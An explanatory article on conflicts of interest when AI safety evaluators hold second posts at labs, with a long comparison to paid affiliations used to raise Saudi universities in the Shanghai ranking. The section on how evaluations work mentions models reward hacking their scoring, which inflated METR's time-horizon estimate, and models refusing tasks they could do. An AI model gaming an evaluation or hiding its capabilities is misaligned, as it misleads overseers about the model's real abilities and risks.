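# Side appointments of AI safety researchers and conflicts of interest in frontier model evaluations

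## Frontier model evaluations and researchers who hold two posts

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test or review of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. The companies that develop frontier models (labs) run many evaluations themselves, and also bring in non-profit organisations, security firms, government institutes and academics. Some of these outside evaluators have a side appointment, which is a second post, paid or unpaid, held alongside their main job. If the second post is at a lab, or at an institution that stands to gain or lose from the evaluation, the evaluator has a stake in the result.

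The class of models that people evaluate most closely changes as the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of labs, counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests, so a model can leave the class without changing.

### How an evaluation works

To test a model's capabilities, evaluators typically choose a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and connect the model to a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. They set a budget, often in tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), let the model work, and score its attempts. They then read samples of what it did, because the score alone can mislead. The model may have refused tasks it could do or exploited a flaw in the scoring (reward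 hacking), or its training data may have included the answers.

Much of evaluation is judgement, which can change the result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes two examples. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours at first, but fell to about 6 when its reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. An evaluator who had stopped at the smaller budget would have reported a weaker model, and a reader who saw only the score could not have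 known that the model was capable of more.

OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a single test and calls the wider judgement about risk an assessment, while Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or the organisation behind it. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about conflicts of interest, since a reviewer's other interests can affect how they read a document as easily as how they run a test. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Tests of dangerous capabilities generate facts, while reviewing a lab's written argument that its model is safe involves analysing evidence, most of which the lab itself has produced. Shlegeris thinks the two need different skills and doubts that the same organisation should do both. A conflicted evaluator could bias a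 test through the choice of tasks, harness and budget, or a review through the decision about how much doubt is too much.

### Who carries out evaluations

The lab that develops a frontier model evaluates it first. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, internal teams typically work in two stages. They first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check this work, repeat it by other methods, or provide expertise that the lab lacks.

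OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company uses outside assessors. Some teams run their own tests on early versions of a model, while others review OpenAI's methods. OpenAI chose a review of its methods for its open-weight model gpt-oss because the experiments involved deliberately retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, which required infrastructure that few organisations outside the labs have. Individual specialists also try the model on problems from their own field and score how much it helps. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline the money, and it never makes payment depend on the result.

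METR is among the evaluators that take no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, instead argues for fair compensation of evaluators in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Commercial security firms such as Irregular, which assessed GPT-5, also evaluate models. University groups build many of the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule), and academics serve as specialists and reviewers.

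The best-known government evaluators are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits them with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

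Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and those with more depended on the labs' goodwill for it. An evaluator who holds no post at a lab can therefore still risk losing access by reporting an unwelcome finding.

### What rests on the result

The most consequential decision that evaluations inform is whether to release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety and security committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, can halt a release it finds unsafe. A result may instead oblige the lab to add safeguards before release. Evaluation results also go into the system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a new model. Customers, journalists and officials read it as evidence that someone has checked the model's safety.

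Labs have also begun to publish longer risk reports and ask outsiders to review them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR pointed out that the lowest probability respondents could choose, when asked whether the model might soon replace an entry-level researcher, was "<50%", which could still mean considerable risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but held that the report's evidence did not establish it. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but did not use it.

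Readers outside both organisations cannot repeat that exercise, because part of the evidence was confidential. They have to rely on METR's account, and how much they trust it depends on how confident they are that no other interests influenced the people who gave it.

### Conflict of interest, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could influence, or reasonably seem to influence, a professional judgement. For an evaluator, that judgement is the finding about the model. The secondary interest may be money, a title, a job offer, continued access to unreleased models or loyalty to a former team. A tie is any connection between an evaluator and a lab through pay, shares, employment, funding, access or family.

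Under this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. Bias is an actual shift in the finding, whether or not the evaluator notices it. It can also work against the lab, since an evaluator anxious to look independent may score a model too low. Misconduct is a breach of the rules, such as inventing a result or hiding a tie that the evaluator had a duty to declare. Someone who owns shares in a lab but scores its model correctly has a conflict without bias, while an evaluator with no ties may still be biased, for instance by attachment to a test they designed.

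In METR's review, five of the 16 Anthropic employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic staff followed up with those five, who then explained or revised their answers. METR warned that a direct conversation could push employees towards reassuring replies. It wrote that it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. People who judge conflicts of interest are usually in a similar position, because they can see the conditions for bias but not whether it occurred.

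Conflict-of-interest rules tend to apply without proof of harm. MIT's research policy (2017), for example, addresses "the possibility of bias" and says that managing a conflict depends on full and prompt disclosure. Disclosure means telling the evaluating body, the reader of the report, or both about a tie. The interest remains, but other people can take it into account. A person who recuses themselves goes further and steps aside from a particular evaluation or decision because of the tie.

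### Five kinds of second post

People who evaluate frontier models, or could be asked to, hold five main kinds of side appointment. Some are much easier to document than others, because board seats are announced but few people publish their shareholdings.

A professor may also work part-time for an AI lab. Boaz Barak states on his own site that from autumn 2025 he is part-time at both Harvard University and OpenAI. In his biography, he describes his OpenAI work as AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Harvard SEAS's staff page, *Boaz Barak*, lists him as Catalyst Professor of Computer Science. Such an arrangement is not irregular. But if a professor with both jobs reviewed the lab's model under the university's name, readers might assume the reviewer had no ties to the lab.

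A full-time lab employee can also accept an adjunct post at a university. Adjunct posts usually carry light duties and little or no pay, but they let the holder list the university on a paper. Bibliographers call listing more than one institution a multiple affiliation. An adjunct has a much weaker connection to the university than a regular faculty member does. Roger Grosse, for example, is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, so his position is closer to Barak's than to an adjunct's.

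An evaluator may also advise a lab or sit on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's company and holds a significant stake in it, announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and its safety and security committee. The Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI who had worked there on evaluating frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the government post in the past tense, but the Foundation used the present tense and added a footnote that makes sense only if he kept the post. It said that, as a senior technical adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. One plausible reason for including other companies' models is that a verdict on a competitor's model also affects OpenAI's position, though the footnote gives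 no reason. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

Kolter, the committee's chair, holds even more roles. His website lists him as a professor and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, an OpenAI board member, and co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Board members oversee the lab from within, so ties to OpenAI come with the job. Those ties would become a conflict of interest if he evaluated OpenAI's models as an outside party.

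Government institutes can borrow academics on secondment, where the university remains the employer and lends the person for a fixed term. Any tie to a lab is easy to miss because the lab need not be involved in the secondment. The academic will return to a department that may receive money, computing time or model access from the lab whose model is being tested. The university can also advertise that a member of its staff holds a prominent public role.

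The remaining case is the recent lab employee who now evaluates models and still holds shares in the former employer. This person no longer holds both posts but still has a financial interest in the lab. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to them. He is not an evaluator, but if someone in his financial position became one, a finding that delayed a release could affect the value of their own savings.

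Such overlaps are hard to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and much of the relevant experience comes from having built or tested such models inside a lab. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, before he worked in government. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. He now directs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes outside audits of labs. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch. Brundage is also a fellow at the think tank IFP and advises several other organisations (IFP, *Miles Brundage*). His co-authors on the auditing proposal include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two of the organisations that already do such work.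 A rule that excluded everyone with a past or present connection to a lab would exclude many of the people best able to find faults in its models.

Studies of university rankings have found that institutions offer second posts to prominent researchers because they gain credit from the researchers' names. The same incentive may apply when the researcher's job is to judge the safety of AI models, but how strongly is an open question. Anyone who approves, accepts or oversees such an appointment must work out what each side gains and how much the tie could influence a finding, then decide what to disclose, who should step aside, and how to check that they did.

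## Why institutions offer second appointments: the evidence from university rankings

An institution can gain from a researcher's name even if the researcher does nearly all their work elsewhere. Compilers of university rankings and some research funders judge an institution by the publications that carry its address, and an author can easily add a second address to a paper. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2021) examines how often authors do this, using millions of articles from 40 countries. Such data can show a trend but not why a particular university made a particular offer. The best evidence about motives comes from Saudi Arabia, where universities paid prominent foreign scientists to list them as affiliations, and the scientists' listings changed along with the rules of a ranking that the universities wanted to climb.

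### Full and split counting

The credit a second affiliation brings depends on how the compilers count. Hottenrott and colleagues illustrate this with four researchers at a university U, three at a college C and two at a research institute R. Each publishes one paper, so U comes first with 4 points, C second with 3 and R last with 2.

Two of U's researchers then take second posts at R and list both addresses. Under full counting, every institution on a paper gets a whole point for it. R rises from 2 points to 4 without anyone writing an extra paper, while U stays at 4 and C at 3. Hottenrott and colleagues print the new order as U, R, C, but U and R are tied, so R has moved from last to joint first.

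Full counting now gives 11 points for nine papers. U has lost no points but no longer holds first place alone, so its managers may not notice or mind. Split counting divides one point per paper among the listed institutions. U gets 2 points from the researchers who list only U and half a point from each of the other two, for a total of 3. R also gets 3, with 2 points from its own researchers and half a point from each of the two it shares with U. C still has 3. This removes the surplus points, but R still gains one point and U now loses one.

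In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson change the example so that second posts put a different institution first. The institute's two researchers add the college as a second affiliation, and full counting gives the university 4 points, the college 5 and the institute 2. The college comes first even though the two researchers might spend less than a quarter of their time there. Split counting would give 4, 4 and 1, which still raises the college to a tie for first.

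Neither method records where the work was done. If two people employed by U also list R, all the work for their papers might have been done in U's laboratories, or R might have supplied equipment that U lacked. Hottenrott and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these cases with their data, and they advise against condemning multiple affiliations in general, because researchers and institutions can both benefit from them.

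### The rise in multiple affiliations

Hottenrott and colleagues studied 22.2 million research articles by 15.2 million authors, published between 1996 and 2019 in 26 fields. The articles came from Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and all appeared in the upper half of journals by citation impact. The researchers counted an author as having multiple affiliations in a given year if the author listed more than one institution on at least one article. The share of such authors rose from about 10% to 16%, with nearly all of the increase after 2001. The share of articles with at least one such author is higher because most articles have several authors. It fell from 17.6% in 1996 to 14.7% in 2001, then rose to 32.4% in 2019.

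Multiple affiliations are much more common in some fields and countries than in others. In 2019, 49.3% of neuroscience articles had an author with several affiliations, compared with 13.6% in the arts and humanities. In computer science, the share rose from 12.3% to 24.6% over the whole period. More than a quarter of authors in France and Norway listed several affiliations in 2015, while the share in the United States has stayed at about 9% since 1996.

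An author who changes employer before an article appears may list both the old and the new one, and two readers commenting on the blog summary said they had done this after short contracts. Some of the increase may therefore reflect mobility or insecure work rather than second posts.

The data also include few of the second posts that matter most for AI evaluation. About 60% of multiple affiliations joined two academic institutions, such as a university and a public research institute. Affiliations with a company were rare, even in computer science and engineering, and so were those with a government body. Scopus does not always recognise small firms as companies, and when Hottenrott and colleagues checked 100 institutions of unknown type, about 20 were companies. Even allowing for that, a professor with a part-time job at an AI lab would have been unusual in this sample, which ends three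 years before the release of ChatGPT.

Much AI research appears at conferences, but the study sampled journals. It included items that Scopus classes as conference proceedings only if they came from a publication in the sample, so it probably missed most papers from the main AI conferences. The computer science figures are therefore a better guide to academic computer science in general than to the people who evaluate frontier models.

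### Did competition for funding cause the rise?

Second appointments began to increase fairly suddenly in the early and middle 2000s, when many governments started to concentrate research money on selected universities or centres through competitions known as excellence initiatives. To win, a university needs a strong publication record soon, and it can get one faster by giving established researchers a second appointment than by training its own.

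Hottenrott and colleagues tested this explanation in 17 countries using difference-in-differences. For each country, they measured the change in the probability that an author listed several affiliations on an article after the first excellence initiative. They subtracted the change in 22 countries that had not significantly altered how they fund science. For example, if the probability rose by 15 percentage points in the reforming country and by 4 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 11 points.

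The estimates were largest for Norway and France, at about 11 percentage points each, and Russia, at about 9. Spain, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia had moderate, significant increases, and Denmark, China, Germany, Israel and Canada had increases of about 2 to 3 points. The United Kingdom, Italy, Japan and South Korea showed no significant rise over the full period, and in Poland the probability fell by about 2 points relative to the comparison group. The study's blog summary lists only the United Kingdom and Italy as exceptions, but the full results also show no lasting effect in Japan and none at all in South Korea.

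Hottenrott and colleagues point out that the United Kingdom and Italy assess their universities' research but did not shift funding as sharply as some other countries. They suggest that selective funding, rather than assessment alone, encourages multiple affiliations. This is plausible, but it does not explain Japan, South Korea and Poland, which all introduced selective funding.

The method assumes that, without the reform, each country would have followed the same trend as the comparison group. The trends were close before 2002, which supports the assumption, but affiliations also rose afterwards in countries that had no excellence initiative. Each calculation also includes only one reforming country, and the standard errors, which are clustered by country, tend to be too small in that situation, so some of the 2-point effects may not be real. The estimates for Norway, France and Russia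 are large enough to take more seriously.

Even if the effect is real, universities were not necessarily buying names. The estimates for France and Russia are similar but quite possibly have different causes. French policy at the time was to bring universities and the centres of the national research organisation, CNRS, closer together to make them more visible in international rankings. Hottenrott and colleagues say this can directly explain the French increase. A scientist in a joint laboratory who began to list both the university and CNRS was describing their workplace accurately. In Russia, publication performance and multiple affiliations rose soon after the funding began, and Hottenrott and colleagues took this as a sign that universities had hired outside talent.

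Authors who publish in the highest-impact journals are also more likely to have several affiliations. Hottenrott and colleagues see this as a sign that institutions seek out people who will improve their rankings. The same pattern would appear if successful researchers simply received more offers of every kind, or if work in those journals more often needed equipment from two places.

The blog summary describes a 2013–2015 survey of 2,389 scientists in the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan that covered why researchers accept second appointments. Contacts, prestige, access to resources and the chance to teach mattered to them, while personal income was rarely an important motive. Income mattered more when the second post was for something other than research, such as teaching. *What is behind multiple institutional affiliations in academia?* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2021) examines these motives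 in more detail. Most people in the survey were therefore probably not selling the use of their names, which makes the Saudi contracts unusual.

### King Abdulaziz University and the Shanghai ranking

The data company Clarivate publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers, who have written several papers among the 1% most cited in their field. The list, previously produced by Thomson Reuters, is based on a citation index that leaves out conference proceedings, so it too gives a poor picture of AI research.

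The list matters to universities largely because of the Academic Ranking of World Universities, usually called the Shanghai ranking. The number of highly cited researchers makes up 20% of a university's score, and most of the rest depends on Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals, articles in *Nature* and *Science*, and total publications (ShanghaiRanking, 2024). SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions* (2023) notes that the number of highly cited researchers is by far the easiest part of the score to influence. A university can recruit a highly cited researcher at any time, but a Nobel laureate counts only for the university where they were working when they won.

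SIRIS Academic estimates that one such recruit can move a university up more than 100 places if it ranks low and has few others. *Paper on Highly Cited Researchers* (2014) summarises work by Lawrence Cram and Domingo Docampo, who found that this indicator mattered a great deal to the scores of some universities. They singled out 13, nine in the United States and four in Saudi Arabia.

In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that Saudi universities were paying well-known scientists from Europe and the United States to list the universities as a second affiliation. The scientists also agreed to visit for a few days a year, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Saudi universities suffer from purge of list of highly cited researchers* (2024). King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, one of these universities, offered lucrative adjunct professorships and received little from the holders beyond the use of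 their names.

Lutz Bornmann and Johann Bauer of the Max Planck Society in Germany measured the result three years later. Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* (2014) reports that they first counted only the main affiliation of each researcher on the new highly cited list. The University of California system led with 179, followed by Harvard with 106 and Stanford with 56. When they added second affiliations, California rose to 198 and King Abdulaziz University came second in the world with 163.

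The figure of 163 may count some people more than once, because a researcher who qualifies in two fields appears on the list twice. That could explain why SIRIS Academic's figures for 2014 total 156 for all of Saudi Arabia, with 27 researchers listing a Saudi institution as their first affiliation and 129 as their second. By either count, the great majority had their main post elsewhere. Yves Gingras of the University of Quebec at Montreal found that 82% of the highly cited researchers who listed a Saudi institution were based abroad and listed it only as a second affiliation. South Africa had the next highest share, at 45%.

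### How the ranking changed its rules

ShanghaiRanking divided credit equally between a researcher's institutions until 2011, according to Study International's *The Shanghai Rankings (Academic Ranking of World Universities) 2014 Part 1*. By then King Abdulaziz University had signed scores of researchers to part-time contracts. In 2012 ShanghaiRanking began to ask researchers how they divided their time, a change that *The Shanghai Rankings 3* (2012) links directly to those contracts. If a researcher did not reply, ShanghaiRanking gave second affiliations 16% of the credit, the average share among those who had replied. The first affiliation received the other 84%, as the copy of the rules kept by ELTE, a university in Budapest, confirms.

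These weights were still in use when Bornmann and Bauer released their paper in July 2014. They believed that the ranking already ignored second affiliations, but Aguillo (2014) corrected them on a mailing list by quoting the published rules. Later that year, ShanghaiRanking began to count only the primary affiliation, the one a researcher gives as their main institution.

Sources date this second change to either 2014 or 2015, and SIRIS Academic has used both years. The new rule began in 2014 but at first covered only half of the indicator, because it applied only to Thomson Reuters' new list of highly cited researchers. That list had just replaced an older one, and The PIE News' *USA universities top Shanghai global rankings* reports that the 2014 ranking gave the two equal weight. By 2022, the rule covered the whole indicator (ShanghaiRanking, 2022).

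To see what each rule did, suppose that all nine researchers in the example of U, C and R are highly cited and that two of U's have second posts at R.

| Rule | U | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (until 2011) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 84% to the first affiliation and 16% to the second (from 2012, if the researcher gave no figures) | 3.68 | 3 | 2.32 |
| Primary affiliation only (from 2014, for the new list) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
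| Primary affiliation only, after the two researchers name R as primary | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each change reduced the credit R received for a second affiliation, eventually to zero. But counting only primary affiliations also gave R more to gain from persuading researchers to list it first. Under the equal split, the two researchers brought R one point in total. If they now name R first, they bring it two, which moves R to the top of the ranking and U to the bottom. The rule therefore depends on researchers accurately reporting which institution is their main one.

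### From second affiliation to first

In the years that followed, highly cited researchers increasingly listed Saudi institutions first rather than second. SIRIS Academic found that the number with a Saudi institution as their primary affiliation grew from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022, while the number with one as their second affiliation fell from 129 to 10 by 2020. If the universities had mainly wanted collaboration or advice, they would have had little reason to care which affiliation came first.

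SIRIS Academic (2023) put the 2022 total at 112 in a shorter report that April, but gave 109 in its larger May report and again when it analysed the next year's list, so 109 is the better figure. According to the April report, Clarivate recorded 44 of the 112 as connected to Saudi institutions only through research fellowships, not through their main employment. A year before, Clarivate had recorded only nine people this way.

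Three-quarters of the researchers with a Saudi primary affiliation in 2022 also listed an institution abroad. In the other countries that SIRIS Academic examined, the share was 0 to 13%. Double affiliations are common in those countries too, but most join two institutions in the same country, such as a university and a hospital. SIRIS Academic found just one Saudi case of that kind in nine years.

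It then traced the histories of 139 researchers who had listed a Saudi institution first and one in China, Spain, the United States or five other countries second. About half (49%) had originally listed the foreign institution first and later moved it to second place. Another 9% changed their listings repeatedly, in some cases every year. The remaining 42% had listed the Saudi institution first from the start. Some of them may really have worked there, while others may have agreed to the order before they first appeared on the list, and the list alone doesn't show which.

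The Spanish newspaper *El País* reported in 2023 that many of the researchers had received payments to change their affiliation without having to change employer, and that an agency had earned commissions for persuading them. In *Saudi Universities Rapid Escalation in Academic Ranking Systems*, Alhuthali and Sayed (2022) describe a similar preoccupation with affiliations inside Saudi Arabia. Alhuthali works at King Abdulaziz University, and Sayed at another Saudi university. They write that researchers with local grants had to publish in well-ranked journals, and that the first author had to list the funding university first or even as the only affiliation.

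The benefit of a higher rank to the Saudi universities is less obvious. Alhuthali and Sayed observe that the usual rewards hardly apply. Public universities in Saudi Arabia charge no tuition fees, so they cannot earn more by attracting foreign students, and a cap on foreign academics limits whom they can hire. But rank was a national goal in itself. Vision 2030, the government's development plan, aims to have five Saudi universities among the world's top 200. A university can therefore value a famous name highly even if the name brings in no income, as long as someone the university answers to cares about its rank.

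Alhuthali and Sayed argue that the foreign researchers took local research money that early-career academics at the same universities might otherwise have received. The researchers' foreign employers lost ranking credit. In March 2023, *El País* reported that the University of Córdoba in Spain had suspended a full-time chemist without pay for 13 years over his affiliations. He had listed King Saud University in Riyadh as his primary affiliation. He told the newspaper that Córdoba would drop 300 places in the Shanghai ranking without him. SIRIS Academic calculated that Córdoba would not lose any places, because the ranking already gave King Saud all the credit for him. Córdoba ranked about 840th, and would have ranked about 687th if he had listed it first. Both positions are estimates, because ShanghaiRanking places universities outside the top 100 in broad bands.

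SIRIS Academic objects that the wrong institution got the credit. It does not claim that the research was wrong, or that anyone changed a result to suit a Saudi university. Alhuthali and Sayed come closer to criticising the research when they write that nobody could realistically produce a paper every two days, a rate they found at King Abdulaziz University. But a very high output is not bias towards a sponsor, and a chemist's results are seldom about the university the chemist lists. An evaluator with a second post at the lab whose model they are testing, by contrast, produces findings about the institution that gave them the post. The Saudi case is therefore good evidence of why institutions make such offers, but no evidence of whether a second post changes its holder's conclusions.

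### The fall after 2022

In the first list published after the *El País* reports, in November 2023, the number of researchers with a Saudi primary affiliation fell from 109 to 76. At King Abdulaziz University, it fell from 31 to 12. SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* estimated that the university would fall more than 50 places as a result, out of the top 200.

SIRIS Academic could explain only part of the fall. Thirteen researchers had changed their primary affiliation to an institution in another country, while 52 had disappeared from the list. Clarivate may have excluded them under stricter criteria, their citations may have dropped below the threshold, or they may have asked to be removed after the bad publicity. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that Clarivate had removed about 1,000 names worldwide, and attributed this to fraud. *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布*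 (王 and 宛, 2026) describes the checks used for the latest list, which look for extreme output, excessive self-citation, and odd patterns of publication and citation. Such checks could remove a very prolific researcher with a Saudi affiliation even if nobody at Clarivate checked where that person worked.

The change among researchers with Spanish posts is easier to interpret. Eleven people on the 2022 list named a Saudi institution first and a Spanish one second, and nobody did in 2023. In Spain, *El País* had published its investigation, Córdoba had suspended its chemist, and ethics committees had begun to examine other cases. Gingras had recommended in 2014 that universities at least ensure that their full-time professors listed only their own university. Pressure from employers and the press may have ended these dual listings within a year, which the ranking's rule change had not done,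 although stricter screening at Clarivate could have removed some of the same people. The practice did not stop everywhere. Twelve researchers moved their primary affiliation to Saudi Arabia in 2023, and 51% of those listed there still had a second affiliation abroad.

The number fell even further the following year. Alhuthali and Sayed found that almost all the highly cited researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university founded in 2009, worked there full-time with no second affiliation. Each year KAUST publishes its number of highly cited researchers and its share of the Saudi total. KAUST (2025) reports 14 in 2024, or 61% of a total of about 23, and 16 the next year, or 59% of about 27. Clarivate (2026) released the latest list on 18 November, and Arab News' *KAUST tops Saudi universities with 16 researchers* (2026) gives KAUST's share as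 70%.

| List | Saudi total | KAUST | Other Saudi institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 | 15 | 94 |
| 2023 | 76 | 18 | 58 |
| 2024 | about 23 | 14 | about 9 |
| 2025 | about 27 | 16 | about 11 |
| 2026 | about 23 | 16 | about 7 |

The worldwide list hardly changed in size, with about 7,000 researchers in 2022 and 6,802 in 2026. KAUST's number also stayed roughly level, so the fall came from the other Saudi institutions. In 2022, most of their highly cited researchers had listed a second institution abroad. Arab News names five Saudi institutions besides KAUST on the 2026 list, but not King Abdulaziz University.

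## What each side gains from a safety researcher's second post

The Saudi universities paid for names that a ranking would count, and the ranking counted them regardless of what the researchers had discovered. How far the same incentive applies in AI safety depends on what an institution gains from offering a second post, who measures that gain, and whether it varies with the researcher's conclusions. Universities and labs differ on all three, most sharply on the last.

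### What a university gains

A university that gives a safety researcher an adjunct title gets its name on that researcher's papers. Funders and ranking compilers count the papers regardless of their conclusions, so the university gets the same credit whether the researcher finds a model dangerous or safe.

That credit is small for evaluators. Much of their work appears in system cards, in reports on their own websites and at conferences, none of which count towards the highly cited list. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would probably add nothing to a university's Shanghai ranking, so a university that cared only about rank would gain more by recruiting another prolific chemist.

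A university can gain more from the lab than from the ranking. In 2014 DeepMind, which Google had just bought, recruited seven Oxford academics, three of whom remained professors there. *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) reports that Google gave their departments a "significant seven-figure sum" as part of the deal. Such money depends on the company's goodwill, so criticism could put it at risk. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he would probably never speak out against a specific company unless he knew it was doing something really bad. He said a lesser complaint made no business sense because it was usually "part of a bigger relationship". His exception would cover a grave danger, but most unwelcome findings about a model are less serious, such as a safeguard that fails too often or a test that the lab ran badly.

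### What a lab gains

Labs gain advice, recruits and credibility. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites earlier findings that companies work with universities partly to win public trust, raise their perceived value and meet future employees. Tiku (2026) writes in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that academics hired by AI companies keep some of the authority of an outside expert. For example, Chad Jones, an economist on leave from Stanford who works at Anthropic, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026. Anthropic said he serves on it as an independent expert.

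A lab can also appoint an academic to help oversee it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on risk. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced his departure as senior adviser on generative AI to its arts and sciences faculty. As adviser, he had helped the faculty get access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. He remains a professor and a member of the faculty's committee on generative AI. Apart from any boost to its reputation, Anthropic gets a trustee who has long experience of running a scientific institution and whose main job is elsewhere.

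The value of a respected researcher's name to a lab is hard to estimate, because customers, officials, investors and job candidates each form their own impression of the lab and no one adds these up. The closest measurement comes from a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that papers with ties to industry had about twice the impact of independent ones, based on data from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research online. The cause could be the companies' exclusive data, their publicity campaigns or the kind of researcher they choose to fund.

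### Where the comparison with rankings holds and fails

The comparison holds best when the institution values the researcher's name more than their work. One test is whether it would still want the researcher if it had to keep the appointment secret. King Abdulaziz University would have had little reason to, since it received little besides the listing. A lab would still want someone who spends three days a week building its tests, and Boaz Barak's part-time safety work at OpenAI seems to be this kind of post. An adviser who joins two calls a year and appears on the lab's website is much closer to the Saudi case.

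ShanghaiRanking changed a rule to stop giving universities credit for a researcher's second affiliation. The comparison with AI labs fails here because no one sets how much more officials trust a lab when a professor's name is attached to it, so no one can reduce that trust by changing a rule.

The more serious difference is that a lab can gain from the evaluator's verdict itself. A favorable one may let it release its model sooner or avoid the cost of extra safeguards. If a hypothetical lab is worth $500 billion and a critical finding lowers its value by 2%, its shareholders lose $10 billion. A professor's name on the lab's website is probably worth far less.

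A lab has some reason to want an affiliated expert to be independent. An expert who approves of everything gives the lab no credibility, so a lab that wants credibility has to accept some unfavourable verdicts. But this incentive depends on outsiders being able to tell an independent evaluator from a compliant one, which is difficult when much of the evidence is confidential. A lab that tolerates minor criticisms for the sake of its reputation may also still resist one that would stop a major release.

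### What the researcher gains

The most visible benefit is pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records. In 2021, earnings at the top 1% level were about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in universities, both in 2015 dollars. The industry figure includes income from vested shares and exercised options, but not the value of unexercised options or gains on shares the researcher still owns, so it understates what someone with shares or options in a fast-growing lab may have at stake.

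Equity also becomes more attractive when a lab is about to go public, because listed shares are easier to sell. According to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said expected listings, computing power and data draw professors to labs.

Computing power may matter as much as money to many researchers. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) reports that Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind because safety research on frontier models needed data, computing power and a budget on that scale. According to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, her Berkeley colleague Joey Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. He expects most of his colleagues who joined AI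 labs on academic leave to stay there. Someone on leave may correctly call themselves a professor while hoping the lab will make the job permanent.

A post can also give a researcher access to unreleased models and a lab's internal records. Most outside evaluators have only an ordinary user's access, so a post may be the only way a researcher can study the questions they care about. The access normally ends with the post.

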